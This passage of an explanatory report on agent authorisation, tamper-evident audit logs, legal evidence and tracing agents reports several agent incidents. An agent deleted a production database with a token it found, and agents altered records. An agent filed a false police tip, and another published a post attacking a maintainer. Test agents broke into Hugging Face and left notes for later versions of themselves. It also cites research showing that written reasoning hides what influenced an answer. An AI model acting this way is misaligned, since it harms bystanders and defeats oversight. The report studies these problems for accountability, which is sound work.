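The intersection rule has had little practical testing. Besanson's experiment was a simulated procurement task, which the paper presents as a check on the design under controlled conditions. The rule also applies to each action separately, so in the gym example, ten sub-agents could each make a $40 booking and spend $400 in total without breaking it. A user who wants to limit total spending has to specify that limit, and the system has to track spending against it.

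The same difficulty arises with information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to read its user's calendar, location, email and contacts. Even if it had permission for every step, the assistant could combine these sources to work out relationships that none of them reveals alone.

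### Valid calls with no task behind them

In a long chain, the user's request may be lost before any action is taken. Surapani and colleagues describe a main agent that summarises the request and gives a sub-agent only part of it. The sub-agent then calls an outside service with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. The service can authenticate the call, meaning it can confirm that the credential is genuine and identify the program it belongs to, but it cannot connect the call to anything a human asked for.

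A booking company that receives a request with a valid sub-agent key can't tell whether the user wanted to book the class, only wanted to know the price, or had already given up on the idea. Besanson describes a subtler version of this problem, in which the records link each action to an agent, but after several handovers nobody can see how the last action relates to the original user.

Organisations often have trouble making this connection even for their own agents. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports results from the Alliance's online survey of 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Of the respondents, 28% could reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all the environments where the agents ran, 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not do it at all and 16% were unsure.

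Strata Identity (2026), which sells identity management software, presents the 28% figure as the share of organisations that can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. But the survey's wording also covers tracing to a system, so the share that could always name a person may be smaller. Strata paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Respondents also described their own abilities and weren't asked to trace an actual action. The figure is best read as a rough sign that most organisations don't claim to have complete tracing.

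Some 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys as credentials for their agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords. Neither normally includes the user's task, so an investigator would have to find the instruction elsewhere, even with a well-kept log of these credentials.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor was running on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Andrew's case. Both sides have published first-hand accounts. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote his just over a day after the deletion, before anyone had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later wrote one for Railway, the company that hosted the database.

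According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. It encountered mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. It searched for an API token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove PocketOS's web domains. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live data within nine seconds. The backups appeared to be gone too.

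Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's server accepted the request because it was authenticated, just as it would have accepted a command from a developer or an automated script. The token was genuine, belonged to the customer's account and gave access to everything in that account.

The two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have avoided this. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token and that the easiest option gave this token more access than the work required. A token for the whole project might still have allowed the deletion if it covered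 the live environment. Crane's demand for limits on individual operations addresses the case more directly, because a token that could only change domains could not have deleted data.

Nobody appears to have authorised the deletion. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that he had never asked it to delete anything and that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment. As in the gym case, the agent's own explanation is weak evidence. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, which adds some support because Railway might have benefited from blaming its customer. But Railway presumably relied on Crane for that information, and the agent's full log would be better evidence than either account.

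Factual attribution is fairly easy in this case because the token leads to PocketOS's account and Crane says which agent used it. But the token would be misleading evidence of permission, because Crane had created it for a different purpose and never gave it to the agent for this task. Under the intersection rule, the agent should have had only the permissions common to the staging job and the token, which did not include deleting live data. Railway could not apply the rule because it knew nothing about the staging job.

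By the time Crane wrote, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he had spent a day helping rental businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Their customers had been arriving to collect cars that the system no longer showed as reserved. Railway later recovered the database and changed its API to give customers 48 hours to undo a deletion.

### From permission to consent

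Even a narrow, properly signed permission may cover actions the user would have refused. South and colleagues distinguish between the resources an agent may use, such as a folder or an account, and the task it may carry out. Computers enforce resource limits well. If a folder is read-only, ordinary software can block every attempt to change its files, however the agent interprets its instructions. Tasks are much harder to turn into rules. "Draft a financial report" could involve hundreds of different actions, and the user is unlikely to have thought about most of them.

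OAuth permissions mostly describe resources and types of action. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which allows an agent to send email but doesn't specify the recipients, the contents or the reason. A user who asked the agent to send a reminder to one colleague and a user who asked it to send an announcement to 500 customers might have granted the same permission. A newer OAuth extension lets an application request more detailed permission for a particular transaction, but someone, or some program, still has to work out those details from what the user said.

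South and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the permissions. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write to the directories for a project called Alpha but not to any financial folders. The model converts this into a list of permitted directories and a rule that blocks "financials2023". The user checks the list, corrects it if necessary and approves it, and ordinary software then enforces it. This division of work is sensible, but it relies on the user noticing if the model has left out a folder. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work, and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats converting a task into permissions as out of scope.

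A token may also remain valid after the agent has finished the job or the user has changed the instructions. Surapani and colleagues note that a call may be appropriate as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth. An investigator who finds an unexpired token therefore needs to know what was happening in the task when the agent used it.

Asking the user before important actions gives much better evidence of what they authorised. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 69% of respondents required human approval before an agent accessed sensitive data and 62% before it made a financial transaction. But people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". Surapani and colleagues recommend saving requests for decisions that matter and showing the user the exact operation, the data involved and what led the agent to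 propose it. A record of what the user saw would be much stronger evidence of consent than a record of a click on "Allow".

A delegation credential might not have settled the gym case. If Andrew had signed a permission to "manage my gym bookings", it would not have covered a stranger's reservation, and a careful booking system would have refused the cancellation. But the gym's system allowed it, so anyone judging Andrew's responsibility would still have to decide what he meant when he asked about moving to the top of the waitlist. The legal tests for the authority a person has given, or appears to have given, don't depend on what a server allowed. Andrew's authorisation of the email to the software company is in much less doubt, because he approved it before the agent sent it.

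## Keeping records that can serve as evidence

Andrew's approval of the email is easy to establish because the draft and his reply are in a WhatsApp thread. Anyone else who wanted to rely on it would need a copy of the thread and some reason to believe nobody had edited it. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what an agent was told, what it did and under whose authorisation. Its value as evidence depends on what the software recorded and who has been able to change the record since.

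### What to record

Suppose that a gym member's agent cancels a stranger's reservation and the stranger complains. The agent's software might have recorded this invented entry:

```
entry:        3 of 5
time:         2026-11-12 08:14:07 UTC
user:         member 4471
agent:        booking agent 2.3, session 91ab
instruction:  "Get me into Thursday's 6 pm class" (entry 1)
inputs read:  waitlist page (copy saved as file 88)
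tool call:    cancel_reservation(class=2207, reservation=c19e)
approval:     none requested
result:       accepted; reservation c19e cancelled
```

The entry needs the parameters, in brackets after the tool's name, because "cancel_reservation" alone would also fit a member giving up their own place. The saved copy of the waitlist page matters because the page will have changed by the time anyone investigates. An investigator could also check the copy for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to make the agent follow a stranger's instructions. The investigator can tell from the words "none requested" that the agent went ahead without asking. If the approval field were missing, the investigator couldn't rule out that the user had approved the cancellation and the software hadn't recorded it.

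Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a reusable software component that produces entries like this one. It writes to the log before and after each action and when an error occurs, so the log shows that the agent attempted an action even if the program then crashed. Yu also wants each action linked to the request that triggered it. In Yu's abbreviated code example, however, the entry for an error contains the action and the error message but leaves the session and the time at default values, so an investigator might struggle to match a failed cancellation to the conversation that led to it.

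*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework from three IBM employees, also proposes recording the agent's goals and plans, and whether a human approved, modified or refused each high-impact action. It proposes keeping every version of the rules the agent had to follow. Otherwise, a company that tightened its rules after an incident could have trouble showing which ones applied when the incident happened.

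When several agents share a task, the log also has to cover what passes between them. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff that identifies the agent that acted, the company that built it, the instructions it received and its output. Without such a record, an injured person might know that three companies' agents took part but be unable to show which one caused the harm, and a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault among the companies.

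Srinivasan identifies OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software monitoring data, as a possible basis for such records. Its published conventions for AI agents represent a task as a tree of timed operations that share a trace number. For example, one operation might be running an agent, and another, beneath it, a call to a tool. The conventions also set standard names for the agent, the conversation, the model and the tool, so an investigator can combine logs from different companies' software.

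Engineers designed these conventions mainly for finding faults, and the defaults reflect that. Under the conventions, software should not record instructions, messages or model outputs unless someone turns this on, because they can be large and sensitive. Recording a tool's parameters is also optional. A company could therefore follow the conventions and still be unable to show what the user asked for or whose reservation the agent cancelled.

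After an international meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a report on managing the risks of agents. It divides the work of logging among the parties involved. The developer builds the logging system and gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the system to its purpose and protects the logs. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the combined logs coherent. Someone like Andrew, who runs an agent at home, is responsible for most of these jobs himself and has little reason to do them until something goes wrong.

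### Showing that nobody has changed the log

Whoever controls the computer that stores a log can edit it. Engineers can't always prevent this, but they can make edits detectable with a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. The same data always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

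In a hash chain, the software combines each log entry with the hash before it. Call the entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and start from an agreed value h₀. Then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. For the five entries in the gym example, the software would calculate:

- h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)
- h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)
- h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ e₅)

Suppose someone later changes entry 3 to show the agent listing classes instead of cancelling a reservation. The hash of h₂ and the new entry no longer matches the stored h₃. The forger can replace h₃, but h₄ was calculated from the old h₃, so h₄ is now wrong. Correcting h₄ makes h₅ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

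However, a forger who holds the whole log can recalculate h₃, h₄ and h₅ in a fraction of a second, and the altered log will then pass every check. A company that keeps the log and its hashes on its own server can do this at any time, so its chain is of little use as evidence against the company.

The solution is to store the latest hash where the company can't change it. The company might publish h₅, or send it to another organisation, which adds the time and its own signature (countersigning) without needing to see the log. If the company later changes entry 3, its recalculated h₅ will differ from the published or countersigned one. To avoid this, it would need two versions of the log with the same final hash. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 should take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

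Publishing hashes protects only the entries logged before the latest published hash. If the company publishes one every hour, it has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. It could also keep two logs and give the customer a hash from one and the regulator a hash from the other. The customer and regulator could detect this by comparing the hashes they received.

A hash chain is inconvenient when a dispute concerns only one of many entries. To connect entry 3 to the published hash, the company has to supply every later entry, including those of other customers. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, the four in pairs to get two, and the last two together to get a single hash called the root, which the company publishes.

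To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The stranger's lawyer can calculate the root from these and compare it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. A million entries need 20, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' security certificates, already uses Merkle trees.

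Neither method can reveal an event that the agent's software never logged, or correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If the software had skipped the cancellation, the chain would still be valid and the root would still match. Bengio and colleagues describe the AGENTSAFE approach as making logs "tamper-proof", but Khan and colleagues' own term, "tamper-evident", is more accurate.

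### Comparing two parties' records

An event missing from the agent's log is easier to find if someone else recorded it. If the booking company's server logged a cancellation from the agent's session at 08:14 and the agent's log doesn't show one, someone has to explain the discrepancy.

Two records are also harder to fake than one. The agent's user would like the log to show that the gym's system invited the cancellation, the booking company would prefer it to show an attack, and neither can change the other's copy. If the logs agree despite these opposing interests, they are much more convincing than either one alone. An honest mistake, such as a wrong clock, usually affects only one log, so comparing the two can reveal it. These advantages disappear if both logs come from the same source, as when the booking company copies the agent's own description of its actions into a database.

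If the logs disagree, one is wrong, but comparing them may not show which. Signatures can help. If the agent signs the full details of a cancellation request, the booking company has a record that it could not have forged. The company can return a signed receipt with the same details and the result, which the agent's software stores. The company can then prove what the agent requested, and the user can prove how the company responded.

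The agent should not be able to edit either record. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe agents that altered records and mislabelled a transcript. An agent with general access to its user's computer may be able to open its log like any other file, so the software should send each entry to a separate system that accepts additions but no changes.

### The agent's own explanation

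Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can preserve it. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that this written reasoning may not show how the agent actually reached its decision, and later research on reasoning models supports them. The warning matters for evidence because lawyers would want to read the reasoning as a record of why the agent cancelled the reservation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time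 on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

The experiment tested older models on exam questions, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent booking a class. But it shows that a model can write a plausible argument for its answer and omit what changed that answer. An investigator who reads that an agent cancelled a reservation "to test the system" should therefore check that explanation against the other log entries. Records of similar earlier tests may support it, but it may be less credible if the agent cancelled the reservation seconds after the user asked to move up the waitlist and then immediately checked the user's new position.

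A log of written reasoning is still useful. It may contain a reference to a web page or an error message that the investigator can look up, and it can show that a particular idea was present before the agent acted. But the investigator can't rely on it to rule out other influences on the agent.

### Finding the responsible step

A complete and accurate log of a long task may contain hundreds of steps by several agents, and someone has to work out which agent and step caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, draws on 184 failed tasks carried out by 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure, discussing the cases they were unsure about.

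The benchmark must define the responsible step, which Zhang and colleagues call the decisive error. It is the earliest step in a failed task at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one, and letting the task continue from there, would have led to success. The agent that made this error is the responsible agent.

The researchers tested three ways for a model to find the error in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first decisive error, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in finding the responsible agent and only 14.2% in finding the exact step. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

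Later methods improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) asks the model to work out the hidden causes of the failure, propose a correction and predict what would have happened next. It found the exact step in 47.5% of the cases from automatically generated agent systems, compared with 16.7% for the baseline method. On the longer logs from hand-designed systems, it reached 29.3%, up from 12.1%. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead uses a small model trained for the job, with training data made by replaying failed tasks with corrections and inserting errors into successful ones. The model outperformed much larger general-purpose models by up to 18 percentage points. Models have advanced a great deal since 2025, and current ones may do better.

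Higher accuracy would make it quicker to find the relevant part of a log, but it would not settle who was at fault. The benchmark covers tasks that failed for the user. In the gym example, the cancellation advanced the user's task and the loss fell on somebody else, so there may be no decisive error to find. Even when a task fails, the earliest step whose correction would have saved it may involve no wrongdoing. If an agent reads a wrong price on a supplier's website and orders too much, correcting the reading would have prevented the loss, but so would a spending limit, which the deployer never set and which therefore doesn't appear as a step in the log.

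### Using a log in a US court

In US federal court, a party that offers a log as evidence must show that it is what the party claims it is. The threshold is low: Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log authentic. For a computer-generated record, the party can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of appearing in court, if the other side has notice and a chance to object. The same rule covers copies that an expert has verified, usually by comparing hashes. A matching hash shows that the copy is the same as the original file, but it doesn't prove that the original was true.

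Hearsay is the other main obstacle. The rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. But the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker and coordinates that Google Earth had automatically placed on an image were not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. The court treated doubts about the program's accuracy as a matter of authentication.

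The same reasoning should apply to the automatic parts of an agent's log, such as the time of a tool call and the server's response. The user's typed instruction comes from a person, but the hearsay rule doesn't stop an opponent from using a party's own words against that party. An employee's note explaining why they approved a payment may qualify as a business record if the company made it at the time as part of its regular practice and the opponent can't show that it is untrustworthy.

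An agent's written explanation fits these categories poorly. The hearsay rule may not exclude it, because no person asserted it, but the agent can't testify under oath or be cross-examined. A court could admit the explanation as a genuine record of what the model produced and let the jury decide how much it reveals about why the agent acted. The evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that it reveals little.

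In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, properly applied. A plain list of tool calls probably wouldn't have to pass this test. An AI model's conclusion that step 212 caused the loss is closer to what the draft was meant to cover. A method that finds the right step less than half the time would have difficulty passing.

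### How long to keep it

The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most explicit logging duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires the system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
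- Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers that control the logs.

The EU has postponed these duties. For listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore be covered from December 2027. An agent that books gym classes would ordinarily not be high-risk, so the duties would not apply to it.

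Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The AI Act clearly requires automatic logging, but Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence. It requires records that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, and for most systems it doesn't specify which fields to record. A provider could probably comply with a log that would not settle a dispute over what a particular user had approved.

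Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, deals with agents more directly. It is voluntary and applies to organisations that build or use agents. It calls for tracking individual agents and establishing who is accountable for each. Since agents produce so much data, it advises organisations to decide what to monitor and to prioritise high-risk actions, such as changing a database or making a payment. This is sensible for an organisation monitoring its own systems, but it may help outsiders less, because the organisation can misjudge which actions will hurt them.

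Six months is short for a legal dispute. In England, for example, people usually have six years to sue for breach of contract. A company can choose to keep its agent's logs for longer, but they may contain the user's messages, calendar and contacts, as well as details about strangers who never agreed to be recorded. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask for their data to be deleted, although an organisation may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or a law requires it to keep the data. The mere possibility of a future lawsuit is a weak reason to keep everyone's conversations indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the private information in logs makes them a target for attackers.

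Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks everything after it, so a company that may need to delete personal details can store them separately and put only their hash in the chain. Deleting the details then leaves the chain valid. If the deleted text was short, such as a name, someone could hash a list of likely names and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes the number as well. The chain will then show that an entry existed and when, but nobody can recover what it contained.

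A party to a US lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records as soon as it can anticipate the case. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to it. Courts can also override a company's normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The continuing duty ended that September. Courts can also order parties to hand over records, and the EU's new product liability directive gives claimants another way to obtain them.

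### The tip that nobody read

A false murder tip in Philadelphia shows what can happen when nobody looks at good records. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), from the American ABC News and not the Australian broadcaster that reported the gym case, quotes most of the text. There was no witness behind the tip, because Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

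From the first night, Anthropic had a transcript of the test and the police website had a stored copy of the tip. But a filter marked the notification email as spam, and no one at the police department reviewed it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the name and contact fields were blank, so an officer who opened the tip would have found nothing in the form that pointed to Anthropic.

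Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July. Novaknown reports that the company started with cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones, including this one, until last. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude had sent it, and told the police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, the police then found the submission in their own records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told the police as soon as it completed its technical review, although the police say it had stopped the testing process on the day it found the tip.

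Once someone read the transcript, factual attribution was straightforward. Anthropic was the model provider, the deployer and the user, and the police record confirmed what its model had sent. The surviving instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but, as Anthropic acknowledged, they did not forbid it to submit forms. An investigator can therefore see that the tip resulted partly from a gap in Anthropic's instructions. The company's view that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" is less certain, because it concerns the model's reasons, and nothing in the form indicated that the text was an example.

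Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August, while the tip sat unread. The government processed none of them. Reading the July transcript promptly might not have prevented these submissions, but it would have warned Anthropic that its agents were submitting real forms on government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, that was largely because the spam filter stopped the false tip from reaching detectives, which also meant the police did not discover it.

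No company can have people read every transcript, so Anthropic uses software to search them. The software can miss things too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search overlooked a break-in from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check, a classifier that monitors agents as they work. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic had deliberately sent Claude to public websites in that test. An alert whenever an agent was about to submit a form to a police department would have been more useful.

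## Tracing an unknown agent from the outside

Anthropic could explain the false murder tip because it had run the test and kept the transcript, while the Philadelphia police had only the form. Most people harmed by an agent are in the same position as the police. They can see what the agent did to them, but someone they can't identify has the instructions, the log and the account details. If the agent carried no identifier, they have to trace it from its behaviour.

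### The MJ Rathbun post

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project accepted contributions only from people. A blog post then appeared on the agent's site, accusing Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the post to 11 February and still lists the agent's deployer and model as unknown.

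Shambaugh could see the agent's blog and its account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. With a reader's help, he compiled the times of its public activity there. According to his analysis, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours after it started. He took this as good evidence that software was acting by itself, but he could not tell from it who had started the software. He asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they liked. To prove the agent was theirs, they could send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

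Someone came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh relayed their account in the last post of the series in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). They said they had run the agent on OpenClaw, on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything it was doing. They described it as a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and mostly answered its messages in five to ten words. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went up. However, one line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The most likely explanation is a missing "not", but nobody can check with the writer because they are anonymous.

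Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without human direction, 20% that the person directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. The speed of the research favoured the first explanation, as did differences in typing. The person's own statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had plain apostrophes. But the person could have messaged the agent throughout the 59 hours. They also waited six days to come forward and supplied no activity logs, so outsiders could see only what the agent did on GitHub.

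These odds are the judgement of one well-informed victim, and the missing logs could change them substantially. Shambaugh also wanted the edit history of the agent's personality file, because the file included the line "Don't stand down". The person said they didn't know when that line had appeared, and the agent was able to edit the file. Shambaugh found some clues to the person's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He has a plausible explanation of the attack, but he still doesn't have a name to put on a legal complaint.

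### Two halves of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, had far more resources than Shambaugh when agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company's AI tools sorted into a timeline within hours. The company still could not tell which model the intruder had used. It might have been a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves.

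OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own tests of hacking ability, but they saw no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the test's agents had stored in an account at an outside service. When they passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These matches connected the two investigations, and OpenAI announced the result on 21 July.

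OpenAI (2026) stressed in that announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity, although the alert came three days after Hugging Face told the public.

The outside account belonged to an uninvolved customer of that service, whose login details were already exposed on the internet. The agents had also relayed some of their activity through an application that another company's customer was running. An investigator who traced the activity only as far as either customer would have accused a bystander.

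After OpenAI identified itself, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of material. These included everything about the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model involved, earlier unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, and notes that agents had apparently left for later versions of themselves. The letter did not require OpenAI to hand anything over, but it warned of sanctions for spoliation (destroying or losing evidence) if a lawsuit followed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

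States later issued subpoenas, which are formal demands for evidence, but they could do so only because they already knew which company to ask. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one on 24 August. California's followed on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported another from Delaware on 2 November.

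### Sending a signal through the agent

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection because both were investigating in the same week and talked to each other. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such a connection deliberately. An agent that relies on a hosted model has to send the model much of what it reads. The model provider records each call against an account but can't see the agent's actions. Under the proposal, the victim, who can see the actions but not the account, puts something distinctive in front of the agent and asks the provider which account sent it in.

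The request would come from an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. MJ Rathbun makes a convenient example because it checked GitHub for mentions of itself and replied to them. A search for its account could have gone like this:

1. The authorised body invents a signal, such as a reference code that nobody has used before, and includes it in a comment addressed to the agent.
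2. The agent reads the comment and passes the text to its model. The body notes the time and allows a margin for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. The body sends the signal and the time window to each model provider that might be involved.
4. Each provider searches the text its models received in that window and lists the sessions that contain the signal, along with their accounts.
5. The provider can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or preserve the records until it receives a valid legal demand for them.

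Unlike a prompt injection, the comment does not tell the agent to do anything. The search takes place inside the provider, so the authorised body never sees other customers' conversations. Nobody has to register an agent in advance, which the voluntary identifiers discussed earlier would require. Using several providers would not necessarily have protected MJ Rathbun, because one of them would have processed the comment, and investigators need only one account to start with.

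When an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised body has to place the signal somewhere the agent is likely to go next, such as a page it keeps returning to, and set up an alert for when the agent reads it. If the body guesses wrong, it learns nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone.

A planted signal works only if the agent is still active. Andrew's agent had probably finished with the gym's website before anyone could have complained. Chocron and colleagues' definition also covers any sufficiently long text that the agent read and that is unique within the time window, so the signal might not need to be planted. If the string of letters and digits identifying the removed member was long enough and the agent passed it to Claude, Anthropic could have searched for it afterwards, provided that it still had the logs. The experiments tested planted signals, so how well this would work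 is unknown.

### Exact strings and properties of meaning

A reference code is an exact string, so the provider can find it with an ordinary text search. In the tests, the search recovered every code that reached the model intact. Some codes don't arrive intact, even when nobody is trying to hide. An agent that takes phone calls may transcribe a code incorrectly, and one that browses the web may summarise a page and leave the code out.

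Chocron and colleagues therefore also use properties of meaning, such as a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation or the purpose and layout of a web page. These can remain after summary or translation. The provider looks for them with a classifier, a model trained to recognise each property.

One such property identifies nobody, because many callers are angry at any given moment. The authorised body instead draws up a list of n properties, secretly picks k of them at random and writes those into the message. Call the chosen set K, and call the set that the classifier finds in a session F. The session counts as a match if

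|F ∩ K| ≥ m

This means that at least m of the k chosen properties are present. For conversations, the researchers used a list of 30 properties, and choosing 5 of them gives 142,506 possible combinations.

Combining properties reduces false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that each property turns up in 20% of unrelated sessions, independently of the others. If the body planted one property, a fifth of unrelated sessions would match. If it planted five, 5.8% would contain at least three of them, 0.7% at least four and 0.03% all five. Requiring more matches (a higher m) therefore reduces false matches, but it also makes the provider more likely to miss the right session if the classifier overlooks a property or two. Real properties are not independent, since an angry caller is also more likely to be curt, so the error rates have to be measured.

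### What the tests found

The researchers tried the method in three settings. For conversations, they had a model generate 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges and used about 180,000 of them to count false matches. For web pages, they marked pages drawn from 10,000 real ones and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. The third setting was a set of 15 hacking exercises, which an agent attempted in a closed environment, with 150 unmarked sessions for counting false matches. With five planted properties, the results were:

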